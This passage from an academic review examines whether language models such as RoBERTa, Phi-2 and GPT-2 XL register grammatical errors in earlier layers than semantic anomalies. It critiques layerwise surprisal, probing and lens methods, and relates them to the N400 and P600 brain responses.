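Graded surprisal could still explain these results. Masked accuracy counts a pair as correct however small the preference is. "Sheriffs" might be only three times less probable than "defendants", while "laughed" is thousands of times less probable than "landed". If hidden states moved away from ordinary text only when a word was extremely improbable, the table would look much as it does, and categories would not be needed to explain it. Li and colleagues prefer the surprisal gap partly because accuracy hides the size of a difference, but they report no such measure for the model's predictions, so this explanation can't be ruled out.

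The hamster sentences come closest to a matched comparison, since Warren and colleagues wrote them in sets of three that share a control. RoBERTa gives "entertained" a lower probability than "explored" in every pair, but it gives "lifted" a lower probability than "explored" in only 45 per cent of pairs, which is no better than guessing. Li and colleagues suspect that the models did poorly because Warren and colleagues chose controls that were not very likely. Whatever the reason, the selectional violation ("entertained") is also much less probable than the other fault, so both hypotheses predict that it will have a larger effect on the hidden states, as it does (0.944 against 0.750).

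It isn't clear why the two methods differ. Li and colleagues mention that the Gaussian score adds up every token in the sentence, whereas the masked method uses only one position, and that the placeholder changes the model's input. The first difference could matter a good deal, because in a 15-token sentence, small, irrelevant differences at 14 tokens can hide a modest effect at the verb. But when Li and colleagues scored each BLiMP sentence by its most surprising token alone, accuracy fell from 0.830 to 0.773.

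The 0.750 accuracy for "lifted" contradicts the claim that commonsense anomalies leave no trace. All six accuracies for this task are multiples of 0.05, which fits 20 pairs remaining from the original 30, so 0.750 would be 15 correct out of 20. With 14 correct, the result would not have been significant. The Gaussian method also had twelve chances to beat guessing on commonsense anomalies (four tasks in each of three models), so one success by luck wouldn't be surprising. Still, if the differences follow a bell curve, 75 per cent correct corresponds to a gap of about 0.67, which is hard to call near zero. One or two pairs with large differences in the wrong direction could reconcile the accuracy with a near-zero gap.

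Small samples also make the null results less reliable. With 30 pairs, a surprisal gap has to reach roughly 0.37 to be distinguishable from zero, compared with about 0.04 for a BLiMP task of 2,000 pairs. A test with so few pairs could easily miss a weak but real response to commonsense anomalies.

The commonsense tasks also differ from the semantic ones in the kind of word they change. Four of the five semantic tasks change a verb, while three of the four commonsense tasks change or reorder nouns. Among the semantic tasks, RoBERTa is least accurate on BLiMP's animacy task, the only one that changes a noun. Its only success on a commonsense task is with the "lifted" sentences, the only ones in that group that change a verb. With so few tasks this may be a coincidence, but it's also possible that hidden states simply react more strongly to an unexpected verb than to an unexpected noun.

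### Two models without the late semantic stage

In BERT and XLNet, only the morphosyntactic tasks produce clear surprisal gaps. BERT does slightly better on accuracy than the plots suggest, scoring above chance on three of the five semantic tasks (0.644, 0.681 and 0.727). But its Gaussian accuracy is only 0.528 on the set that includes the sentence about a plane laughing on the runway.

When BERT predicts the masked verb, it still gives the control verb a higher probability than the anomalous one in every pair of the set that includes the laughing plane. Its masked accuracy is at least 0.955 on the other three sets of psychologists' semantic sentences. So a model can treat selectional violations as improbable even when this method detects no shift in its hidden states away from those of ordinary text. If RoBERTa's late semantic gap reflected a type check, BERT would have to make the same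 predictions without such a check or run one that doesn't show up as distance.

XLNet, which has about the same capacity as BERT, does badly by both methods. On Osterhout and Mobley's sentences, its Gaussian accuracy is 0.302. A score that didn't respond to the anomaly should give an accuracy near 0.5, the same as guessing, so something else about the control sentences must reliably raise their score. The same influence could push scores in the right direction in another model or set of sentences, which is a reason for caution about the other results.

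RoBERTa had the most training data of the three models and is the most accurate by either method. Li and colleagues conclude that the response to anomalies depends on the model's architecture and the amount of training data, but the three models differ in several respects at once, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters. In *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), the doctoral thesis that grew out of this and related work, Li admits that there is often no satisfactory explanation when the same procedure gives different results on different models, because the differences between architectures have little to do with the concepts of linguistic theory. Finding the cause would require training many versions of a model that differ in one respect at a time. Li also warns that BERT's deficiencies may not be those of language models in general, and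 expects the method to outlast the particular findings.

### The pilot who amazed the airplane

The task from Pylkkänen and McElree is the exception within RoBERTa. "The pilot amazed the airplane" clearly violates a selectional restriction, because "amazed" needs an object that can be amazed. But the task's surprisal gap appears in the early layers, as it does for agreement errors.

Li and colleagues suggest that the early and late layers may not divide along the line between syntax and semantics. They compare this with the N400 and the P600, two brain responses that each seemed to match one kind of anomaly until later experiments showed otherwise. Researchers now believe that no standard dichotomy, such as syntax versus semantics, captures what triggers an N400. Li and colleagues leave it to later work to determine what separates the early layers from the late ones.

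The early gap may arise because the verb in this task clashes with its object, whereas in the other four semantic tasks it clashes with its subject, or with the phrase after "by" in a passive sentence, which plays the same role. Models may find it easier to learn from text the restrictions that verbs place on objects than those they place on subjects. The clashing words in "The pilot amazed the airplane" are also separated only by "the", but closeness can't be the full explanation, since "hamster" is right next to its verb in "Corey's hamster entertained". Seventy pairs of a single type are too few to test these explanations. Word frequency could also cause the gap, if the substituted verbs tend to be rarer than the ones they replace.

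### Word frequency in the lower layers

Rare words are a particular problem for this method, because a high score in a lower layer may mean only that the sentence contains one. Li and colleagues computed the layerwise surprisal of every token in 5,000 further sentences from the corpus and compared it with the token's frequency. In the lower layers of all three models, surprisal was strongly related to frequency, with rare tokens lying farther from the centre of the Gaussian than common ones. The relation weakened towards the upper layers, and by the last layer it had disappeared in XLNet, though a little of it remained in BERT and RoBERTa.

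This is probably because most tokens in any text are common, so a Gaussian fitted to ordinary text mainly describes the region where common tokens lie. When Li and colleagues projected RoBERTa's hidden states onto two dimensions at layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, the rarest 20 per cent of tokens occupied a separate region at each layer. The correlation fades in the upper layers, which Li and colleagues couldn't explain, but the projections don't show the separation fading there.

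*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) had found something similar by measuring how much each layer changes a token's vector. In the lower layers of a left-to-right model, the amount of change depended on the token's frequency, but this dependence weakened towards the top. The paper tentatively suggests that the top layers mostly serve to predict the next token, for which the current token's frequency matters less. This explanation may not apply to masked models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which aren't trained to predict the next token.

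Evidence from a different method confirms that frequency shapes the hidden states of both models. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, studied two positions, out of the 768 in BERT's hidden states, where the model's parameters are unusually large. The size of the numbers at these positions correlated with the token's frequency in training text far more strongly than at randomly chosen positions. At one position the correlation was strong in the first layers and weak in the last ones, as expected from the results of Li and colleagues. At the other it was weak in the first and last layers and peaked around layers 4 to 6. RoBERTa also had one position of each type. The influence of frequency therefore doesn't decline steadily with depth everywhere in the hidden state. At some positions it is strongest at about the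 depth where RoBERTa's morphosyntactic gaps have just appeared.

Frequency can distort a surprisal gap in two ways. If the anomalous words in a task are mostly rarer than the control words, the lower layers will show a gap that has nothing to do with the anomaly. This is one possible explanation for the amazed airplane. If the anomalous words are sometimes rarer and sometimes more common, the average difference may be unaffected, but the differences will vary more. The gap is the average difference divided by the standard deviation, so it shrinks. Suppose a category mismatch adds 5 to a sentence's layerwise surprisal at every layer. If differences in frequency produce a standard deviation of 20 at layer 3 and 3 at layer 10, the gap is 5/20 = 0.25 at layer 3 and 5/3 = 1.67 at layer 10. The mismatch would seem to appear late even though it raised surprisal equally at every layer.

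This problem should affect agreement errors less, because "disgust" and "disgusts" are forms of the same word, while "landed" and "laughed" are unrelated. The difference between early and late layers could therefore come partly from how the pairs are built. The psychologists' control of word frequency reduces the problem, and the early gap for the amazed airplane shows that scatter doesn't always hide the effect of changing a verb. Among the commonsense tasks, the sentences from Chow and colleagues avoid the problem entirely, since both sentences in a pair contain the same words in a different order. They show no gap, but without a masked accuracy for that task, we can't tell whether the models register the reversed roles at all.

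Frequency may also matter less in newer models. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) measured how far each token's embedding moves from its own average during training. Rare tokens generally moved further than common ones, but in two EuroBERT-family models the correlation with frequency was weak (about −0.2 and 0.1). This measure differs from layerwise surprisal, so the result doesn't settle whether the lower layers of such models would be easier to interpret.

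An experiment could remove most of the influence of word frequency by crossing subjects with verbs, as in "The plane landed", "The plane laughed", "The pilot landed" and "The pilot laughed". At each layer, one would measure how much replacing "landed" with "laughed" raises the score when the subject is the plane, then subtract the increase when the subject is the pilot. Each noun and verb is added once and subtracted once, so the words' individual contributions cancel out and the remainder depends on how they combine. Suppose this remainder first appeared at layer 9 for mismatches and at layer 3 for a similar crossing of singular and plural forms. The order that Li and colleagues found in RoBERTa would then be much harder to attribute to word choice.

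## Do other models and methods find the same order?

The order reported in 2021, with agreement errors registering in RoBERTa's early layers and most selectional violations in its late ones, comes from one model and one measure. If it holds for language models in general, it should also appear in larger left-to-right models and with other methods of examining a layer. Several later studies appear to confirm it, but most of them test only one kind of fault or use "semantic" in a different sense.

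### Phi-2 and the baker who bakes sunlight

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou studied Phi-2, a left-to-right model from Microsoft with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They generated 1,520 sentences from a template that combines a profession, a place, a verb and an object. Half of the sentences end in a violation, such as "The baker near the school bakes sunlight" instead of "The baker near the school bakes bread".

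At each layer, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou joined all of a sentence's hidden states into one long list of numbers, rescaled them and took the average. They then tested whether a simple classifier could tell plausible from anomalous sentences using only that average. They measured its success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen plausible one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Only layers 18 to 30 did reliably better, with a peak of 0.723 at layer 22. They conclude that the model registers semantic anomalies only after a substantial part of its processing, and compare this with theories of human reading in which people work out a sentence's structure first.

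The failure below layer 18 is weak evidence about what Phi-2 has computed there, because averaging the numbers discards nearly all the information in them. If an anomaly raised half of the numbers by 1 and lowered the other half by 1, the average wouldn't change, but a probe with a separate weight for each number could easily detect the anomaly. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou also tried adding the median, the variance and two measures of the distribution's shape, but no combination reliably beat the average alone. Like the average, these statistics don't record which numbers changed.

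Averaging over the whole sentence weakens the signal further. Phi-2 processes text from left to right, so if every word is one token, only the representations of the last two of the eight tokens, the final noun and the full stop, can differ between the two versions of a sentence. A shift of 1 in the average of those two moves the sentence's average by only 0.25, and the other six tokens add variation unrelated to the anomaly.

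The nouns are a further problem, because each profession has a fixed expected object and a fixed violation. "Sunlight" can therefore appear both in the sentences used to fit the classifier and in those used to test it, a risk Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou acknowledge. A probe with thousands of weights could learn a list of violation nouns and succeed even at the initial lookup, before the model has combined "sunlight" with "bakes". Their classifier has only one weight and a threshold, so it can't memorise a list, but it could still respond to a general difference between the two sets of nouns. The expected objects in their examples include bread, vegetables, books and meals, while the violations include sunlight, moonlight, electricity and whispers. If nouns for intangible things happened to have a higher average at layer 22, the classifier would work without detecting any clash between noun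 and verb. To rule this out, the experiment would need other sentences in which "sunlight" is a suitable object.

*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes a design that avoids much of this. Many of its sentence pairs reverse the roles in an event, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", so both sentences contain the same words. When each layer was probed, both versions of a sentence also went into the same set, either the data for fitting the probe or the data for testing it.

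Even a perfect measurement of Phi-2's response to "sunlight" couldn't show that semantic anomalies register later than grammatical ones, because the stimuli contain no grammatical errors. If they had included an agreement error, it might have first affected the average at layer 18 too.

### An early expansion and a later contraction

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou also measured how many directions the hidden states spread out in. Their measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of a cloud of points along its main axes:

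participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If a cloud has a variance of 4 along each of four axes, the ratio is 16²/64 = 4. If the variances are 13, 1, 1 and 1, the total is the same but the ratio is 16²/172, or about 1.5, because nearly all the variation lies along one axis.

In layers 1 to 6, the ratio was higher for the anomalous sentences than for the plausible ones, with the largest difference, 1.9 dimensions, at layer 5. The two ratios were equal at layer 12, and in later layers the ratio was slightly lower for the anomalous sentences. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou suggest that the model first spreads its activity over more directions while it integrates conflicting cues, then settles on an improbable but stable interpretation.

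A simpler explanation for the early difference is that gravity, whispers, unicorns and molecules may be a more varied collection than murals, books, animals and meals. The participation ratio describes a set of sentences, not the processing of any one of them, and it rises when the sentences differ from each other in more ways. Measuring the ratio at the initial lookup would help separate the two explanations, since any difference there must come from the words themselves. The later reversal is harder to explain this way, but it is small, and Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou report no significance test for it.

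### Grammar and meaning in the same model

Testing for an order requires comparing at least two kinds of fault in the same model. In *Decoding Probing* (2024), He, Chen and colleagues did this using the 67 contrasts in BLiMP and GPT-2 XL, a left-to-right model with 48 layers. For each contrast, they trained a probe at every layer to classify a sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical from the hidden state of its last token. They then found the first layer at which the probe reached 99 per cent of its best score for that contrast.

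To find contrasts that require more than recognising certain words, they ran the same test on GloVe, an older system that gives each word a single vector whatever its context. They averaged the GloVe vectors of all the words in a sentence, which discards word order. This average was enough for a score above 0.9 on 26 contrasts, so they left those out. The remaining 41 gave these averages:

- Syntax needed about 14 layers. This group covers argument structure, ellipsis and the rules for moving question words.
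- Morphology, which is mostly agreement, needed about 16.
- The interface between syntax and semantics needed about 20. It includes errors such as "The truck has ever tipped over" and "Carlos said that Lori helped himself".

This order resembles RoBERTa's, with agreement before meaning, but the faults in the last group concern where words like "ever" and "himself" may appear, not whether planes can laugh. BLiMP's animacy violations count as argument structure, which He and colleagues put in the group that needed the fewest layers. Their GloVe test may have excluded these pairs, since an inanimate noun could be enough to identify the bad sentence. Either way, the study doesn't support the idea that selectional violations register late.

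The order might also reflect the structure of the sentences. He and colleagues measured each sentence's complexity by dividing the depth of its syntactic tree by the number of words, and found a correlation of 0.58 between this measure and the number of layers needed. If sentences with "ever" and "himself" have more complicated structures than those with agreement errors, that might be why they need more layers. The distance between the fault and the last token could matter too, because attention must carry information about the fault to the last token, where the probe is applied.

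*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* extends the method to versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen with seven or eight billion parameters. It adds conceptual pairs from a collection called COMPS, such as "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture". In both the base and the chat version of each model, probes for grammar generally reached 95 per cent of their best score at an earlier layer than probes for these conceptual pairs did. The grammar probes also scored higher.

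This is the broadest evidence for an early response to grammar, but it compares grammar with facts. The claim that gorillas have flat tails, another COMPS example, is false, but gorillas are the kind of thing that can have a tail, so such a sentence is closer to a commonsense anomaly than to a category mistake.

The study controls for some shortcuts by giving each sentence a random vector and training the same probe on those vectors. If the probe scores r on them, the study multiplies its score on the real hidden states by 2(1 − r), so a score of 0.9 with an r of 0.6 becomes 0.72. This correction lowers scores that a probe could achieve by recognising repeated sentences, but it can't remove vocabulary cues, because the random vectors contain no information about individual words. The study found that the initial lookup already provides enough information to classify the ellipsis pairs. The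 correction also has little effect on the order. If r is about the same at every layer, every score falls by about the same proportion, so the curve still reaches 95 per cent of its peak at the same layer.

Llama 3 needed fewer layers than Llama 2 for the conceptual pairs, while the base versions of the two models did not differ significantly on grammar. Both models have the same number of layers, so something about how Meta trained or built Llama 3 must have moved the conceptual information to earlier layers. This is a reason not to treat the late layers as the natural place for meaning.

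Many researchers have studied syntax layer by layer, but direct comparisons are rare. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review, classifies 56 probing studies by where in the model they best recovered syntactic information. It finds that few studies of models' internal mechanisms examine the interface between syntax and semantics.

Good probing scores may not reflect what a model does with the information, either. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models and found that a probe's success at recovering syntactic features didn't predict the model's performance on targeted tests of syntax. Altering the model gives more direct evidence. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) divides the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B into eight groups of four and suppresses negative inputs to a small set of neurons in one group at a time. Suppression in the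 early groups reduced performance on BLiMP the most, particularly for ellipsis and subject-verb agreement. This shows that grammar depends on the early layers, but not that the model registers errors there. Every later layer works on what the early ones produce, so the same suppression might harm the response to a laughing plane just as much.

### Predictions from the middle of the model

Researchers can also read predictions from earlier layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to a hidden state from one of those layers. This gives a surprisal for the next word as if the model had stopped there. According to He and colleagues, the logit lens may distort what the middle layers represent, because training doesn't prepare those layers to predict words directly. The tuned lens tries to solve this by first transforming the hidden state. The transformation is fitted separately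 for each layer so that the layer's predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible. Both lenses measure how improbable a word is, while the layerwise surprisal of Li and colleagues measures distance.

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) used the lenses to compare 21 models with records of people reading. For each layer, they measured how much adding its surprisal improved a statistical prediction of the human data based on word length, word frequency and the surprisal of the preceding words. On one collection of stories, surprisal from the first two-fifths of the layers best predicted how long people spent on each word when they read at their own pace. Surprisal from the last fifth best predicted how long they took on a slower task, choosing the right continuation from two candidates. Across the datasets, the N400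 also tended to fit later layers better than eye movements did.

The order of the model's layers does not clearly match the order of human processing stages. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou cautiously compare Phi-2's late response to the N400. But the P600, once tied to syntactic anomalies, comes after the N400, so a strict match would put grammatical errors later than semantic ones, the reverse of RoBERTa's order. Some earlier brain responses have also been tied to syntax, which would fit RoBERTa's order better. When Kuribayashi and colleagues extended their analysis to the P600 and some other measures, they could not confirm that slower human responses match later layers.

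Another of their findings suggests why some errors might register before others. In early layers, the surprisal resembled that of a bigram model, which predicts each word only from the one before it. In later layers, it was more like that of a large model with access to the full context. An error that depends on neighbouring words, as in "the plane land", could therefore affect early predictions, while one that depends on more distant words would affect only later ones. Errors would then register in order of how much context is needed to detect them, whether they are grammatical or semantic. But "the plane laughed" also involves neighbouring words, so a test of this idea would have to vary distance separately from the kind of error.

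Kuribayashi and colleagues did not compare kinds of error, but their later work on garden-path sentences comes closer to doing so. Readers at first misparse these sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". According to *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026), this work found that shallower layers better captured natural reading, while deeper layers better captured the difficulty of syntactically challenging constructions. Garden-path sentences are grammatical, so this doesn't contradict the early response to agreement errors. But it is evidence against a general rule that early layers process syntax and late layers process meaning.

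### Why the depths don't line up

The table compares the results for anomalies, with each layer number given as a percentage of the model's depth. For GPT-2 XL, the last column gives the layer at which the probe reached 99 per cent of its peak.

| Study | Model | Fault | Measure | Onset | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | RoBERTa, 12 layers | Morphosyntactic | Surprisal gap | 25–33% | – |
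| Li and colleagues | RoBERTa | Selectional (four of five tasks) | Surprisal gap | about 75% | – |
| Li and colleagues | RoBERTa | All of BLiMP | Gaussian accuracy | – | 92% |
| Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou | Phi-2, 32 layers | Unsuitable object | One-number classifier | 56% | 69% |
| Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou | Phi-2 | Unsuitable object | Participation ratio | 3% | 16% |
| He and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 48 layers | Syntax | Probe | – | 29% |
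| He and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Morphology | Probe | – | 33% |
| He and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Syntax-semantics interface | Probe | – | 42% |
| *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* | Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen | Grammar and false facts | Probe | – | Grammar before facts |

The measured onset depends heavily on the method. In the Phi-2 rows, the onset for the same sentences is 3 per cent by one method and 56 per cent by the other. It would therefore be a mistake to compare RoBERTa's early onset for agreement errors with Phi-2's late onset for unsuitable objects, even though the result would fit the expected order.

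Onset and peak aren't interchangeable either. The onset is the layer where a signal becomes distinguishable from noise, so testing more sentences tends to move it earlier, while the peak depends on how long the signal keeps growing. In RoBERTa, agreement errors register by layer 4, but accuracy on BLiMP, which consists mostly of grammatical errors, is highest at layer 11, well after selectional violations have appeared. Phi-2's onset at layer 18 is also approximate, because the statistical test showed that layers 18 to 30 as a group did better than chance, which doesn't rule out a weaker signal at layer 17.

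The choice of threshold can reverse the order. Suppose a probe's score for agreement errors rises to 90 by layer 6 and then slowly to 95 by layer 20, while its score for category mismatches stays at 50 until layer 8 and then climbs steadily to a peak of 80 at layer 10. If the threshold is 95 per cent of the peak score, agreement reaches it at layer 7 and mismatches at layer 10. If it is 99 per cent, mismatches still reach it at layer 10, but agreement doesn't until layer 18. He and colleagues tried several thresholds, and the interface between syntax and semantics needed the most layers at all of them, so their order doesn't depend on this choice.

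Surprisal from the lenses has the same problem. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, recorded how the surprisal of each word changed from layer to layer in ten models. For between 60 and 89 per cent of words, depending on the model, the change was not 90 per cent complete until the top fifth of the layers. They chose instead to average the depths of the changes, weighted by their size, which put the typical word between 38 and 50 per cent of the way up. For example, if a word's surprisal falls by 4, 3, 2 and 1 bits in the successive layers of a four-layer model, the weighted average is 37.5 per cent of the way up, but the change is not 90 per cent complete until 75 per cent.

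Lenses and probes also use hidden states from different tokens. A lens gives the surprisal of "sunlight" from the hidden state at "bakes", while a probe for the anomaly has to use the state at "sunlight" or later. Layer 22 at "bakes" and layer 22 at "sunlight" are separate calculations, so a depth measured at one can't confirm a depth measured at the other.

Converting layer numbers to percentages doesn't make models of different sizes comparable, because a stage of processing may not take up the same share of the layers in each model. If checking agreement always took four layers, it would finish at 33 per cent of RoBERTa's depth but at 8 per cent of GPT-2 XL's. The safest comparisons are therefore between different faults in the same model, using the same measure. In most such comparisons above, grammatical faults register before faults of meaning, but only the one in RoBERTa compares agreement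 errors with clear selectional violations, and its result did not appear in BERT or XLNet.

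## Do different layers imply different mechanisms?

In RoBERTa, agreement errors register early, most selectional violations register late and commonsense anomalies hardly register at all. Li and colleagues infer from this that the model detects the three kinds of fault through separate mechanisms. Two mechanisms are separate if they use different computations, so that damage to one could leave the other intact. A layer profile shows only how strongly the model responds at each layer, and a single mechanism can produce all three profiles if it responds more strongly to some faults than to others.

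### One signal with three onsets

Suppose a 12-layer model has only one response to anomalies, and the response grows in proportion to depth. The surprisal gap at layer L is then

gap(L) = G × L/12

where G is the gap at the last layer. Let G be 2 for morphosyntactic anomalies, 0.7 for semantic ones and 0.3 for commonsense ones. These numbers are invented.

| Layer | Morphosyntactic | Semantic | Commonsense |
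|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 1.33 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 1.50 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 2.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If a gap counts as detectable once it reaches 0.5, morphosyntactic anomalies become detectable at layer 3, semantic ones at layer 9, and commonsense ones at no layer. This matches the order published for RoBERTa, even though every anomaly in this example affects every layer through the same process.

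The threshold depends on the number of pairs. With 2,000 pairs of each kind, it would be about 0.04, and the three kinds would appear at layers 1, 1 and 2. None of the commonsense tasks had more than 120 pairs.

The shape of the curves is more informative than the onsets. If faults differ only in how strongly they affect one signal, dividing each curve by its final value should make the curves match. Steady growth across layers doesn't fit RoBERTa well. At layer 11, its accuracies on the psychologists' semantic tasks correspond to gaps of roughly 1.0 to 1.6, if the differences follow a bell curve. If the gaps grew in proportion to depth, they would pass 0.5 between layers 4 and 6, but most stay small until about layer 9. A single mechanism could still explain the delay if differences in word frequency add enough scatter in the lower layers to hide the response.

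The amazed airplane is harder to explain with a single signal, because faults detected with equal accuracy in the final layer should first appear at the same layer. RoBERTa's final accuracy is almost the same for the amazed airplane as for the hamster that entertained a backpack, but the airplane registers in an early layer and the hamster in a late one. Small samples or word frequency could still explain this difference.

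RoBERTa's predictions are another problem for the single-mechanism account. They favour the typical word in most of the pairs about accused sheriffs and defendants, but the model's layerwise surprisal is at chance on those pairs. With a single mechanism, a signal too weak to detect at layer 11 would have to become very reliable by the output. Perhaps the hidden states do carry the preference, but in directions that barely affect the distance used by the Gaussian method. A single mechanism would then remain possible, and the layers where the method first detects each anomaly would be poor evidence for separate mechanisms.

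Two faults that appear at the same layer of one model don't necessarily share a mechanism either, because a layer can carry out many computations at once. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou likewise warn that similar timing in Phi-2 and the human brain doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism.

### The N400 and the P600

Brain researchers once similarly inferred that the brain has one process for meaning and another for grammar. In 1980, Kutas and Hillyard found that an incongruous last word, as in "He spread the warm bread with socks", evoked a larger N400 than an expected one. Agreement errors, such as "The spoiled child throw the toys on the floor", evoked a P600 instead, as *Is There a Processing Preference for Object Relative Clauses in Chinese?* recounts.

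*Category Mistakes Electrified* (Mankowitz, 2023) reviews the experiments that conflict with this picture. Kuperberg and colleagues had people read "For breakfast the eggs would only eat toast and jam". They expected "eat" to evoke an N400, but it evoked a P600 and no significant N400 effect. The verb in "For breakfast the boys would only bury toast and jam" did evoke the expected N400. In a later study, the P600 to sentences like the one about the eggs resembled the response to agreement errors in shape, duration and scalp distribution, although it was smaller. Kuperberg and colleagues suggested that readers briefly try to interpret the eggs as the thing being eaten, which would require a different syntactic structure.

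Kolk and colleagues later found a P600 for "The cat that fled from the mice ran across the room", which violates no selectional restriction. *ERP evidence for different strategies in the processing of case markers* points out that this response could come from general error monitoring or from an attempt to repair the sentence's structure.

The N400 was equally hard to tie to one kind of fault. Dutch readers, who know that their trains are yellow, show an N400 to "The Dutch trains are white". It has the same timing as their N400 to "The Dutch trains are sour" and is only slightly smaller. Even an unrelated pair of words, such as "tulip" followed by "rain", produces a larger N400 than a related pair. Mankowitz concludes that a category mistake is neither necessary nor sufficient for an N400 effect. *Semantic Processing Persists despite Anomalous Syntactic Category* reports an experiment on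 Chinese passives that contradicted the old pairing, with a larger N400 for syntactic anomalies and a late positive response for semantic ones.

The eggs and airplane examples are both selectional violations that pattern with grammatical errors. Both also make sense with the roles reversed, since people eat eggs and an airplane can amaze a pilot. This reversibility can't explain why the airplane example registers early in RoBERTa, because the hamster sentences register late even though a backpack can entertain a hamster.

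Mankowitz also describes the assumptions researchers use to infer processes from brain responses. They generally take a difference in polarity or scalp distribution to indicate different processes. A difference in size indicates only that the same process is more or less active, and a slight difference in timing only that it is active earlier or later. Layerwise surprisal has no counterpart to polarity or scalp distribution, because at each layer it reduces 768 numbers to a single distance. Two anomalies can therefore differ only in the size of the surprisal and the layers where it appears, which by the same conventions would be weak evidence for separate processes.

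A response can also be present but go undetected because another response cancels it. *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation* (Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a strong N400 hid the P600 that followed it, because the negative and positive voltages cancelled at the scalp. The P600 appeared once researchers statistically controlled for how closely the word was related to its context. Similarly, a language model could respond to an anomaly even when the surprisal gap is near zero, if the anomaly moves the hidden state outwards and the substituted word, being more common, moves it back.

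### Two responses from one quantity

Li and Futrell (2024), in *Decomposition of surprisal*, try to derive both brain responses from output surprisal. They suppose that a reader first forms a rough guess about the current word, which may differ from the word on the page. The probability of guessing w when the printed word is x and the context is c is

p_λ(w | c, x) ∝ p₀(w | c) × e^(−λ d(w, x))

Here p₀ is the reader's expectation before the word, which Li and Futrell estimate with GPT-2. The distance d combines differences in spelling and in meaning, and λ sets how much the printed word counts. At λ = 0, the reader's guess depends only on p₀, and as λ grows without limit, the guess becomes the printed word.

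Shallow surprisal, A, is the information needed to get from the expectation to a guess at some moderate λ. Deep surprisal, B, is the rest of the information needed to reach the printed word:

A = Σ p_λ(w | c, x) × ln [p_λ(w | c, x) / p₀(w | c)]

B = −ln p₀(x | c) − A

The sum runs over all candidate words w. A + B is the ordinary output surprisal, measured in nats (natural-logarithm units). Li and Futrell propose that the N400 is proportional to A and the P600 to B.

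Simplified versions of two of their test sentences, with invented numbers, show how this works. In the first, the reader sees "The hearty meal was devouring" after expecting "devoured" with probability 0.98 and "devouring" with 0.02. The two words are close, with a distance of 2, and λ = 1. "Devoured" gets a weight of 0.98 × e^−2 = 0.133 and "devouring" keeps its 0.02, so the reader guesses "devoured" about 87 per cent of the time. That is near the original expectation, so A is only 0.14 and B is 3.77.

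After "The dusty tabletop was", suppose the reader expects "wiped" with probability 0.98 and "devouring" with probability 0.02. "Wiped" is much further from the printed "devouring", say at a distance of 8, so its weight falls to 0.0003 and the reader guesses "devouring" about 98 per cent of the time. The word is exactly as improbable as before, but A is now the larger part, at 3.77, and B is 0.15. In Kim and Osterhout's experiment with such sentences, the meal sentences evoked a P600 and the tabletop sentences an N400.

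Li and Futrell's actual calculations include a similar case. For one set of sentences, GPT-2's average output surprisal was 13.52 for syntactic violations such as "The victims reported the robbery police" and 13.41 for semantic ones ending in "to markets". A was 1.97 for the syntactic violations and 7.99 for the semantic ones, while B was 3.81 and 0.17. (The parts add up to less than the output surprisal because Li and Futrell rescaled the probabilities over a small set of candidates.)

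The split comes from the distance between the printed word and a more probable one, so the theory needs more than surprisal, but it doesn't need to classify the error. An agreement error always has a more probable word close to it, the correctly inflected form, whereas "socks" is not close to "butter".

In three experiments with data for individual trials, shallow surprisal predicted the N400 in all three and deep surprisal predicted the P600 in two. Undivided surprisal never significantly predicted the P600. Some of this agreement comes from tuning, because Li and Futrell chose λ separately for each experiment by looking at the simulated brain responses, with values from 0.6 to 2, and set the weight given to meaning in the distance measure in a similar way.

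GPT-2 also failed to register reversed roles, at least on average. In the sentences about the customer and the waitress, its surprisal at the final verb was 5.49 for the reversed order and 5.50 for the normal one. If RoBERTa is equally insensitive, that would explain why it shows no surprisal gap on the task Li and colleagues took from the same study.

Even if the theory is right about people, it doesn't establish how many mechanisms there are. *A unified information-theoretic model of EEG signatures of human language processing* (2022), which presents an earlier form of the theory, acknowledges that the theory describes what the brain computes but not how it generates the guesses. The two stages also can't simply be early and late layers. If they were, semantic anomalies would register mainly in the early layers and agreement errors in the late ones, the reverse of RoBERTa's order.

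Krieger and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a single surprisal value can explain both the N400 and the P600. In one experiment, people read that John entered a restaurant, left a restaurant or entered an apartment, and then that he "opened the menu". "Menu" is unexpected in the last two cases, but only the apartment case increased the N400. Both increased the P600, after the correction for overlap. If a model gave "menu" the same surprisal whether John entered or left the restaurant, it would match the N400 but not the P600, and if it gave different values, it would match the P600 but not the N400.

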